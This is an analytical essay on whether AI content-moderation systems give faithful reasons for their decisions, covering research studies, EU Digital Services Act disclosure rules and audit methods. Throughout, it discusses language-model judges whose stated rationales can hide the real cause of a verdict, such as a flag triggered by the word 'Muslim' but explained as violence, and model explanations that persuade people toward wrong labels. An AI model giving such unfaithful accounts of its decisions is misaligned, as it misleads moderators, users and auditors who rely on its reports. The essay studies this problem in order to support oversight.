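A platform can try to keep a classifier's speed and accuracy while also giving a written reason for each decision. Designs for doing this differ in whether the written reason can influence the verdict.

| Design | Who writes the reason | Can the reason influence the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter, then a judge | The judge | Yes, if the judge writes it before the label |
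| Model trained to explain, then decide | The same model | Yes |
| Language model that writes up attributions | A separate model, afterwards | No |
| Model that decides in hidden states | A separate decoder, afterwards | No |

### A cheap filter in front of a judge

TikTok's system has two stages. The first compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only those that resemble one. This removes 97.5% of the traffic. The fine-tuned language model checks the rest. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more automatic actions on average, and its precision improved by 19%. Wang and colleagues at TikTok say the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the language model on everything.

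The second stage writes no reason. It produces a single token, "Yes" or "No", and software turns the model's raw scores for the two words, Y and N, into a probability:

p(Yes) = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N)

For the user, the result is again a classifier's score. But a platform could use a judge that writes reasons at this stage instead. At GPT-4o mini's 1.7 cents a video, judging 100 million videos would cost about $1.7 million, while judging only the 2.5% that get through the filter would cost about $41,000. The filter can only clear videos, so every automatic removal would come from the judge and could come with a reason.

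That reason would leave out how the video reached the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless videos it sees, whichever religion they mention. If the filter sends it 10% of harmless videos about Muslims but only 2% of those about Methodists, the platform will wrongly flag 0.2% of the first group and 0.04% of the second. Harmless videos about Muslims would be flagged at five times the rate even though the judge treats both groups alike. No rationale from the judge would reveal this, so an auditor would have to test the filter separately.

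### Training a model to explain and then decide

Some developers fine-tune one model both to classify content and to explain its decisions. *ICM-Assistant* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to image moderation under written rules. ExPO-HM, which Mei and colleagues built for memes, is designed to recover the accuracy lost when a model explains its decision before giving it.

Its training has two stages. First, the model is given each meme with a policy manual that describes types of attack and target groups, and learns to name the right ones. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several explanations and labels for the same meme, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This stage starts with specific categories, such as the group under attack, and moves on to a mixture of tasks that includes deciding whether the meme is hateful.

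An attempt scores points for the right format and the right label, plus a bonus that depends on how sure the model is once it has written its explanation. Mei and colleagues measure this by the entropy of the label:

H = −Σ p(label) ln p(label)

H is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two labels. A right answer earns up to 0.2 if the model is confident. A wrong answer loses 0.05 if the model is confident but earns up to 0.2 if it is unsure. Suppose the karaoke post is a harmless meme in the training data. A model that explains itself and then answers "hateful" loses 0.05 if it gives that answer a probability of 98%, but gains 0.2 if the probability is 50%.

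ExPO-HM's 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes, 82.3 on MAMI and 78.7 on PrideMM, higher than the label-only model on all three. The label-only model had neither the policy manual nor the reinforcement learning, so explaining alone doesn't account for the gain. The best earlier system that gave only labels scored about one point lower than ExPO-HM on each dataset. With enough training, a small model can apparently explain first without losing accuracy.

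The bonus doesn't ensure that the explanation affects the verdict, because the entropy depends on both the explanation and the meme. A model that based its verdict on the picture, without using its own explanation, could still get the full bonus, since the reward doesn't depend on what the explanation cites.

Mei and colleagues offer other evidence of quality. Human raters found that every ExPO-HM verdict they checked followed from its explanation, compared with 96% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They rated its explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, up from 1.6. Low entropy also correlated with high scores from a language model that compared the explanations with human-written ones (−0.78). These results measure coherence and plausibility. To test directly whether an explanation influences the label, researchers could replace it with one written for another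 meme and see whether the label changes.

ExPO-HM leaves human-written reasons out of its first stage because they made the results worse. Starting from human reasons instead of the policy manual lowered the final F1 from 81.1 to 79.2. It also made the explanations less like human ones, lowering their score from 6.2 to 5.7 out of 10.

Human reasons are a doubtful guide to faithfulness in any case. Training on them usually minimises

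loss = −Σ over j of log p( word j of the human's reason | post, earlier words )

This formula doesn't take into account what the model relied on. If annotators wrote "celebrates a killing" but the model based its label on the word "Muslim", training would still make the model more likely to write "celebrates a killing". Training could help when the reason comes before the label, because the model may learn to base its label on the reason, which would make the reason more faithful as a side effect. Developers would have to test for that, because a lower loss doesn't show it.

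### Writing up a classifier's attributions

Another design leaves the decision to a classifier and has a language model describe that decision. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Detecting Harmful Content in Code-Switched Children's Media* (Guillermo, Catapang and Oco, 2026) proposes this for YouTube videos that mix Filipino and English. The paper is a thesis proposal, with a planned dataset of 500 videos and no results yet.

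Their classifier would produce attributions for the words and a heat map for each important frame. Software would keep the hottest tenth of the map, find the connected regions, and compare each region with a list of harm-related terms. A resulting note might be "centre, weapon, 0.81". The language model would receive these notes with the verdict, the transcript and the frames. Using only this evidence, it would write a short report for a moderator.

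The report can't influence the verdict, but readers can check it against the attributions, which they can't do with an ordinary rationale. If the report attributes the verdict mainly to the word "killed" and the attributions rank "Muslim" first, the mismatch is obvious. Guillermo and colleagues also plan deletion tests on the words and regions that the report cites.

This approach has two weak points. The list of terms concerns harm, so a highlighted microphone in a karaoke video might get the label "weapon" because that was the nearest match. The writer can also see the transcript, so it could produce a sensible reason from the video itself and ignore the attributions. The planned scoring, which rates reports by their similarity to human reasons, would reward this. The deletion tests are the better measure, although they inherit any errors in the attributions.

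### Deciding first in hidden states

RealGuard, which Liu and colleagues built on GuardReasoner, reasons without writing out its steps. At each step, it feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of writing a token. It stops when the model's probability of ending its reasoning passes a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

The developers started with a model that wrote out its reasoning about whether the user's request was harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the reply was harmful. They then replaced the written reasoning with hidden states, one question at a time. The 8-billion-parameter version needs fewer than two hidden steps on average, while GuardReasoner wrote about 269 tokens. It decides in 57 milliseconds instead of 792, and its average F1 is slightly higher, at 84.9 against 84.0. A version trained on labels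 alone scored about two points lower, so the reasoning seems to help even when nobody can read it.

A second, smaller model writes an explanation on request in about 245 milliseconds. This decoder reads the conversation and the guard's hidden states. It learns from shortened versions of the written reasons in the training data, and its training can't alter the guard. Those reasons were written before the guard made any decision, so they can't describe how it decided. The decoder therefore learns to write something that looks like a good reason for the label.

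The most informative experiment removed the decoder's inputs one at a time. The percentages are the share of explanations that another language model judged acceptable.

| What the decoder could read | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Conversation and hidden states | 87.7% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% |
| Hidden states only | 59.0% |

A decoder without access to the guard's internal states did almost as well as one with access, so most of what makes these explanations acceptable must come from reading the conversation, which any outside commentator could do. The four-point advantage of the decoder with access suggests that the hidden states add something. Qwen3.5-27B both shortened the reasons used for training and graded the resulting explanations, but people who checked 386 explanations agreed with its acceptability ratings 95% of the time.

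Liu and colleagues say that an explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it reflects what caused the decision, and they include a case where a fluent explanation supports a wrong decision. One test would be to give the decoder the text of one conversation and the guard's hidden states from another. If the explanation always matched the text, it would be based on the conversation rather than on the guard's hidden states.

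## Do explanations help moderators and users catch wrong decisions?

A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict, like the one in RealGuard's published case, does harm only if a reader believes it. Experiments measure how explanations affect people's speed, overall accuracy, trust in the system and ability to spot its mistakes. Only trust and error-spotting are relevant to oversight. Moderators who decide faster don't necessarily catch more mistakes, and their overall accuracy can be high even if they never check the system's decisions.

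Suppose a language-model judge flags 1,000 posts and 900 of the flags are correct. A moderator who approves every flag without reading the post is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 100 mistakes. A more sceptical moderator who overturns 70 of the mistakes, but also 90 of the correct flags, is right only 88% of the time, yet is the only one of the two supervising the judge. Trust matters because it influences which flags a moderator examines.

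### Faster decisions by professionals

Most studies use crowdworkers, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 working moderators from Snapchat for *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a generic one (the text of the rule the post supposedly broke) and 800 with a structured one that highlighted and labelled phrases. For "immigrants are parasites", the structured explanation marks "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

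Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, while generic explanations had no effect on speed. With structured explanations, 36% of moderators were significantly faster and 12% slower. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured version. 80% looked at generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12% ignored them.

The experiment also tested, on a small scale, whether explanations affect how well moderators spot errors. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy on these posts. The explanations apparently didn't mislead professionals who knew their policy well, but they didn't help them catch mistakes either. The best model available was too unreliable, so Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations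 from a human-annotated dataset. The time saved therefore reflects what good explanations can achieve.

### Persuasion towards the wrong label

Crowdworkers are easier to mislead. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used the now-obsolete GPT-3 to generate arguments that each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, that it was not. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

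| Explanation shown | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One tweet said to ban the Nazis before worrying about the author's tweets. Without an explanation, one of three raters found it hateful. GPT-3 then generated an explanation that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", and two of three raters agreed that it was hateful. GPT-3 had to defend whichever verdict it was given, like a language-model judge that writes its rationale after the label.

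Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one given by three other people who saw no explanations. Some labels would differ between any two groups of three, so the explanations may not account for the full 20%. The original annotators had also disagreed on half of the tweets. Such disagreement is normal in moderation. *The Gray Area* (2026) finds that Reddit moderators dispute one decision in seven.

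Better evidence that explanations can do harm comes from posts with a clear answer. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to judge 30 posts, many of them subtle. One read "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", which implies that people from Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who read no explanation and 60.0% of those who read an expert's.

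Correct explanations helped. On a post that denied a trans woman's gender, GPT-3.5's explanation raised the share of correct judgments from 39.7% to 60.2%. Over all 30 posts, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy was about 62% with or without GPT-3.5's explanations. Experts' explanations raised it to 66.5%. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like the Alabama one, but their remaining mistakes may be just as persuasive.

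### Do wrong verdicts come with worse reasons?

Readers could catch wrong verdicts if the explanations for them looked worse. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, found some sign that they do. Eighteen people from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety rated explanations that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and smaller Llama-based models gave for tweets in three languages. The raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on fluency and on content, meaning whether it correctly and fully showed why the text was hateful.

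| Language | Claude, content | Claude, fluency | Llama-based, content | Llama-based, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Both models wrongly flagged more tweets in Greek, where their explanations' content scores fell further than their fluency scores. Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the variation in content scores to wrong classifications. Explanations of wrong classifications scored lower on content but were often still fluent. They also tended to include irrelevant detail, and some exaggerated how toxic the tweet was.

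Padding could therefore be a useful warning sign, and good grammar shouldn't reassure the reader. But the raters were specialists who had also labelled the dataset, and they were asked to criticise the explanations. A moderator who has 18 seconds for a post and reads the explanation before forming a view may not notice the same faults.

### One reason, or arguments on both sides?

Showing people the arguments on both sides may be a remedy, since doing so hardly moved their ratings in Wang and colleagues' table. But length can undo the benefit. The most detailed two-sided explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters did not scroll to the end.

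*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on users who report posts. In the study, 450 people in Germany looked for illegal posts in a simulated feed and chose the law that each one broke. A third had no AI help, another third saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the results don't depend on how good any particular model is.

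| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The two-sided version helped most when the suggested law was wrong but close to the right one. When the suggestion was irrelevant, people more often noticed without help. Part of the difference between the two versions may come from the interface, which highlighted the suggested law in the one-sided version and preselected nothing in the other, so it is uncertain how much the rationale alone persuaded people.

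These figures also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the two-sided version gives more correct choices overall only when

28.0 × e > 4.7 × (1 − e)

which means when e is above about 14%. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports, at 84.7% against 81.6%, while people missed about twice as many of the AI's mistakes. The threshold is rough, because the 4.7-point gap could be chance. A platform that optimised for overall accuracy might still choose the version that weakens oversight.

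Spotting the right law didn't make people better at justifying their choice. Independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons participants wrote, whichever help they had received.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that an uncritical reader cannot inflate. They first ask readers to accept or reject an answer without its justification. This gives four groups: right answers that readers accepted, right answers they rejected, wrong answers they accepted and wrong answers they rejected. Readers then judge with the justification, and the score is

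v = ¼ × (sum of the shares judged correctly in the four groups)

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. In tests on maths and factual questions, with language models as the readers, stronger models scored lower than weaker ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. This could be partly because strong models fail on harder questions. In a small check, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to mean much.

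Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help, but in maths it helped to compare the answer with the model's other attempts and point out inconsistencies. A moderation tool could similarly show the moderator that the judge had cleared the karaoke post in three of ten runs.

### Highlighted words compared with sentences

Highlights are quick to read and contain no argument, so they should mislead people less than written explanations do. Whether they help depends on what they mark. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online to moderate posts with different phrases highlighted.

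| Highlighted | Accuracy | Time per post | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27 s | |
| Phrases that show intent, such as threats | 79% | 33 s | 3.81 |
| Random phrases, as a control for intent | 66% | 38 s | 2.69 |
| Mentions of groups | 68% | 34 s | 3.46 |
| Random phrases, as a control for groups | 64% | 40 s | 2.54 |

People rated group highlights almost as useful as intent highlights, but group highlights barely improved their accuracy. This matters for trained classifiers because their attributions often single out a group's name. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues showed only the targeted group as an explanation, moderators took about four seconds longer and were no more accurate.

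The intent highlights came from a separate model trained on GPT-4o's annotations. They marked what the post meant, regardless of what had moved the classifier's score, so they also did not explain the classifier. Snapchat's moderators saw labels written by people, which did not explain a classifier either.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Some participants saw highlights based on real attributions from LIME, some saw an edited tweet that the classifier would have cleared, and some saw neither. Accuracy averaged 47.6% with highlights and 46.5% with edited tweets. Accepting every flag would have scored 50%, so neither explanation made people good at catching the classifier's mistakes.

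The explanations did affect how people felt. Reading the tweets raised a score for negative feelings by 3.4 points without an explanation but only 1.7 with highlights, perhaps because people could look at a few words and skip the rest. With edited tweets, the score rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for others. Asian participants also finished the whole set faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349 for others, so a platform could save money by assigning such posts to the people they hurt most. The test is old and covers one kind of hate, but it shows that an average effect on moderators can hide harm to one group.

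Sentences have a clear advantage over highlights when a post contains no offensive word. A correct sentence can explain the Alabama joke, for example, but no highlight can. For explicit abuse, a highlighted phrase with a short label is probably better, since it is quick to read and leaves the judgment to the moderator.

### What makes a decision feel fair

*Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) showed players six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Methods from explainable AI brought only minor benefits over the best explanation that games already use. Evidence of what the player had done was essential to making the ban feel fair.

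Being able to contest a decision can also make the process seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research that found this effect but detected none from human oversight. Users may suspect bias when moderators don't explain their decisions. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes how Bengali Hindu users of Quora, a question-and-answer site, accused its moderators of favouring Bengali Muslims, while Bengali Muslims believed the moderators favoured Bengali Hindus.

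Users' sense of fairness is still weak evidence that explanations help them catch wrong decisions. If an explanation persuades the user who wrote the karaoke post that the removal was fair, that user won't appeal and the mistake will stand. A platform that measured success by a fall in appeals would count the missing appeal as an improvement.

### When a false reason is worse than none

Suppose the judge flags the karaoke post mainly because of the word "Muslim", but writes that the post celebrates a killing. A moderator who sees only the post would probably take it as praise, while one who reads the judge's explanation first starts with the violent reading in mind. The explanation also hides the best evidence of a mistake, which is that the word "Muslim" triggered the flag. A moderator who read "flagged for mentioning Muslims" would overturn the decision at once.

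An unfaithful reason can do harm even after a successful appeal. If the moderator overturns the flag, the platform's records will list a misread idiom as the cause. Staff may then add a clause about slang, and the judge will go on flagging harmless posts about Muslims, with other stated reasons. If no reason were on file, staff would at least know they had to look for the cause. The experiments did not test this part of the argument, because they varied whether reasons were correct, not whether they were faithful.

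Defenders of written reasons can reply that a reader can check a reason against the post and the policy without knowing what caused the verdict. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them, get an impartial second look, and receive an explanation in publicly declared terms. Even a reason that doesn't reflect what caused the verdict can meet that standard if the platform has to defend it or reverse the decision.

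Evidence from fact-checking suggests that explanations need not mislead people if they point to something checkable. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who saw explanations that picked out the relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. Earlier studies had found that general summaries could mislead. It warns that selective quotation could still persuade people, especially with long documents. Most posts are short, so a moderator can compare a quoted phrase with the whole text in seconds. A user can easily refute "Celebrates violence: 'killed it'", but "hostile tone towards a protected group" contains little specific to answer.

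However, checking reasons one at a time cannot reveal selective enforcement. Suppose users post 100 abusive jokes about Muslims and 100 about Methodists, all of which break the same rule, and the judge flags 30 of the jokes about Muslims and 90 of those about Methodists. Each of the 120 reasons would fit the post and the policy, so no moderator reading a single case could tell that Muslims were getting less protection.

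## What must platforms disclose, and what do the disclosures reveal?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires platforms to send users in the EU a *statement of reasons* whenever they remove a post, show it to fewer people, cut off its earnings or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's rules. The statement must explain the decision to the user. There are a few exceptions, such as bulk spam. The duty applies however the platform reached its decision, so it covers decisions made with classifiers or language-model judges.

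### A statement of reasons for the karaoke post

Article 17 of the DSA lists what a statement of reasons must contain. Suppose a platform removes the post "My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke". The table shows what the platform might write if a classifier had made the decision, and what it might write if a language-model judge had.

| Required content | With a classifier | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
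| The restriction, with its territory and duration | Removed permanently across the EU | The same |
| The facts relied on | The post's hate speech score was 0.81, above our limit of 0.8 | The post says that Muslims "killed it" |
| Any use of automation | Software found the post and decided | The same |
| The legal or contractual ground | Our rules on hate speech | Rule H2, on celebrating violence against religious groups |
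| Why the post falls under it | The post contains hate speech | The post celebrates the killing of members of a religious group |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Complaint, dispute body or court | The same |

The second-to-last row requires a justification, which can be any argument that connects the post to the rule, whatever produced the verdict. The second row comes closer to requiring the cause, because it covers the facts "relied on in taking the decision". On a strict reading, if the word "Muslim" changed the judge's verdict, a statement that mentions only violence is incomplete. But Article 17 does not explain how a platform should find out what a model relied on, and users cannot check.

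The standard for detail is also loose. A statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must let the user challenge the decision effectively. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard has no benchmark, which leaves platforms to choose the level of detail. The judge's sentence would probably pass, since the user learns which rule applied and can contest it. The classifier's statement is vaguer and looks worse, although its description of the score is accurate. The statement would be much more useful if the platform added that "Muslim" had raised the score most, but Article 17 does not clearly require this.

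The duty also covers only restrictions. If a platform leaves up a reported post, it must tell the person who reported it what it decided and how to contest the decision, but it must give them a reasoned decision only after they complain. If a judge misses an insult against women, as Hy4 often did in Wang and Song's tests, no statement of reasons records the miss.

### What regulators, auditors and researchers can obtain

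Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also send their statements of reasons to a public database that the European Commission runs. The entries can't contain personal data, and they leave out the post itself, so a reader can't compare the stated reason with the content, let alone find out what caused the decision.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors the data and access to premises they need. The audit assesses compliance with the DSA, so an auditor could approve statements that have all the required parts without asking whether the reasons given are the real ones. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively and with regard for users' fundamental rights, so an auditor could reasonably test whether a judge treats religions alike,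 but the DSA does not prescribe such a test.

Of the disclosure rules, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to revealing what caused a decision. It lets regulators require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Only the regulators receive this explanation, and it covers how a system works rather than why it flagged a particular post. Vetted researchers can obtain data to study systemic risks, though a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. They could use data on past decisions to compare how often a platform removes posts about different religions. To show what caused a decision, they would usually also need to run the model on altered posts, and Article 40 does not clearly give them that right.

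### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, but it does not cover ordinary content moderation. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, according to the wording in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That list includes employment, education and migration, but not content moderation. Where the right does apply, the explanation must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", which also does not clearly require an explanation of what led the model to its output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the right does not apply where EU data protection law already entitles the person to an explanation.

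It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, though the date makes no difference for the karaoke post. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Agentliability-eu reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. The EU has since amended the Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows the right in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, but the right still depends on the definition of a high-risk system.

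### What 630 million statements show

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all of the statements, about 630 million, that eight social media platforms sent to the DSA database for the second half of 2025. They compared these statements with the platforms' published summary reports for the same months.

Platforms' reports and their statements on individual moderation decisions are often inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but labelled none of their 237 million statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it made practically every decision on the day the user posted the content.

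Trujillo and colleagues consider X's labels implausible. X attributed these cases to notices, so someone would have had to see and report each post, and a person at X would have had to decide, all within a day. The volume alone would not rule out human decisions, because X submitted only about 218,000 statements, or some 1,200 a day. X also labelled almost all of the content as synthetic media, which suggests that its entries are unreliable more generally.

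None of this proves that a platform hid anything, since companies may define "partially" and "fully" automated differently, and the data aren't enough to determine which source is right. Either way, users can't rely on the label to know whether a person looked at their post.

The two sources differ even in the number of decisions they report. The table counts actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, and these counts should be about equal in both sources.

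| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Affected users may still have received statements. But an outsider searching the database for X's enforcement of its own rules would find nothing, even if X had explained each decision well.

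The reports must also state how accurate the automated systems are. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall, the share of violations that the systems catch, of 0.52. Both figures can be correct. If 100 posts in 100,000 break the rules, and the system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others, it makes 50 mistakes, and its accuracy is 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for adverts, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

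### Rules without clauses

Platforms give little detail in most statements about which rule they applied. Kaushal and colleagues estimated in 2024, as cited by Ranucci and colleagues, that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms, not on a law. The figures for late 2025 look similar on some of the largest platforms. In 99.90% of Facebook's statements and 99.96% of TikTok's, the platform was enforcing its own rules on its own initiative. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms mostly cite a breach of their terms without naming the provision.

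The database's form may be partly to blame. A platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues note that this category's subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. A platform that picks the vague category for a scam is still reporting accurately, because any breach of its rule against scams is also a breach of its terms.

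Ranucci and colleagues tested how well the categories fit by having GPT-4.1 sort the written rules of 31 services into them. The catch-all category received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other. That figure is weak evidence, because a human annotator who checked a sample of 75 passages agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments to specific categories. The overlap in the form itself doesn't depend on the model's sorting.

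Platforms can also explain a decision in free text. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, 23 of them from 2 November 2026. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Under a stricter reading, which required a statement of fact about the particular item, 24 lacked an explanation. The remaining statement named two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use.

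Some entries filled a required field without giving the required information. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. Another explained that its team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the statement would upload. The sample is small, and users may have received fuller notices than the public entries.

A language-model judge could fill every such field with a specific sentence, which would make the database look far better. Under Brandes's ordinary grading rule, "the post celebrates the killing of members of a religious group" would probably earn full marks for explaining how the rule applied, because it names a feature of the post as the basis for the decision. It would earn the same grade even if the word "Muslim" had actually determined the verdict. A regulator who measured progress by how specific the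 statements were could therefore mistake better writing for more honest disclosure.

### What a later check would need

Brandes separates four easily confused properties of a record: whether all its parts are filled in, whether it is specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether it documents the right decision. Software can check that the parts are there and agree with one another. A reader has to judge whether the record is specific enough, and checking whether it is true requires outside evidence.

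Two invented records illustrate the difference. The first concerned a dispute over a label in a dataset, and Brandes rewrote it to show the dissenting vote as agreement. The false version passed all four automatic checks, and only a comparison with someone else's log would have exposed it. The second truthfully described a bad decision about a clinical trial. The system had applied a rule meant for changes made after a study starts to one made beforehand. The record included the relevant dates, so a careful reader could find the error.

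A reader of the record for the karaoke post could spot the misread slang but not the effect of the word "Muslim". To find that effect, someone has to run the system again, which takes a much fuller record than Article 17 requires.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The post as the model received it, with any images, video frames or transcript | Comparing the reason with the content, and finding what the model never saw |
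| The policy and the whole prompt, with version numbers | Seeing which rules applied that day, including text that other companies or software added |
| The model's exact version and its settings, such as reasoning effort and randomness | Running the same post again, or a version with one word changed |
| The raw output, whether a score or a label with its rationale and trace | Seeing what the platform cut or reworded before it wrote to the user |
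| The threshold, and any filter that selected the post | Telling a borderline case from a clear one |
| Any human change, with its author, time and reason | Separating the model's decision from the moderator's |

Brandes checked whether the 35 fields in the public database cover ten questions about a moderation decision, such as who made it, on what material and under which rule. The fields cover four of the questions fully and two partly. They omit the other four, including whether anyone could repeat the decision. Repeating it may be impossible when a language-model judge runs on another company's servers, because the provider can withdraw the model. Brandes would accept such a decision if the record openly included this limitation.

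The platform should also make the record when it makes the decision. Brandes borrows this principle from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons given later. That law does not bind platforms, but the principle would rule out the common shortcut of having a chatbot write a reason only after a user appeals. It would not guarantee that the reason is faithful to how the decision was made, because a language-model judge could write its rationale a second after its label and still meet any reasonable deadline.

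A full record would contain users' posts, some of them private or illegal, so a platform could show it to auditors and regulators but not publish it. The platform would also be producing the evidence about its own conduct. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues falsifying records. Trujillo and colleagues suggest attaching digital fingerprints to platforms' summary report files. If a platform immediately sent a regulator a similar fingerprint of each decision record, the regulator could detect later changes, though not a record that was false from the start.

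### What outside bodies are asking for

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry on 1 October 2026 into how companies should use language models in moderation. It asked for public comments on how to make decisions more transparent to users, how appeals should work and how to test and audit the systems. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, which few outsiders have had. When Meta announced its plans in March, the Board said the likely benefits included better explanations for users, and the risks included bias and invented output. It has not yet published its guidance.

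CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, raised the issue of inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large audiences in a comment to the inquiry. Neither this problem nor selective enforcement between religions would show in any single statement of reasons.

In July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published eight recommendations. York and McSherry (2026) presented them in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* as a way to maintain accountability as the technology advances. The EFF wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, to audit their systems and outside suppliers regularly, and to publish assessments of the effect on human rights. It also wants automation to assist human moderators, not replace them, and asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation.

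The EFF goes further than the DSA on two points. It wants human moderators to decide appeals, whereas the DSA requires only that qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and that platforms do not rely solely on automation. It also wants bias audits to pay particular attention to conflict zones and to languages with little training data. The EFF cites documents leaked from Meta, according to which systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The DSA requires large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which excludes Arabic.

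None of the eight recommendations would have companies show that a stated reason was the real one, though a bias audit could reveal that it was not. Meta shows little sign of progress on appeals. In a November Guardian report quoted by Harrison Dupré, an employee said that even people who know someone at the company struggle to reach anyone who can help with a difficult case.

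## How can an auditor test whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

An auditor has to change the word "Muslim" in the karaoke post and run the system again to find out whether that word led the system to flag it. A single changed verdict proves little, because some systems give different answers to the same post from one run to the next. The auditor should therefore repeat the swap on hundreds of posts and read the system's stated reasons wherever the verdict changes.

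### What each level of access allows

| Access | With a classifier | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only | Compare removal rates for similar posts about different groups | The same, and look for reasons that other decisions contradict |
| Unlimited queries | Run swap and cue tests, estimate attributions by hiding words | Run swap and cue tests, read the reasons |
| Logs and prompts | Check the threshold, any earlier filter and past scores | Test the exact prompt, read full traces, rerun past decisions |
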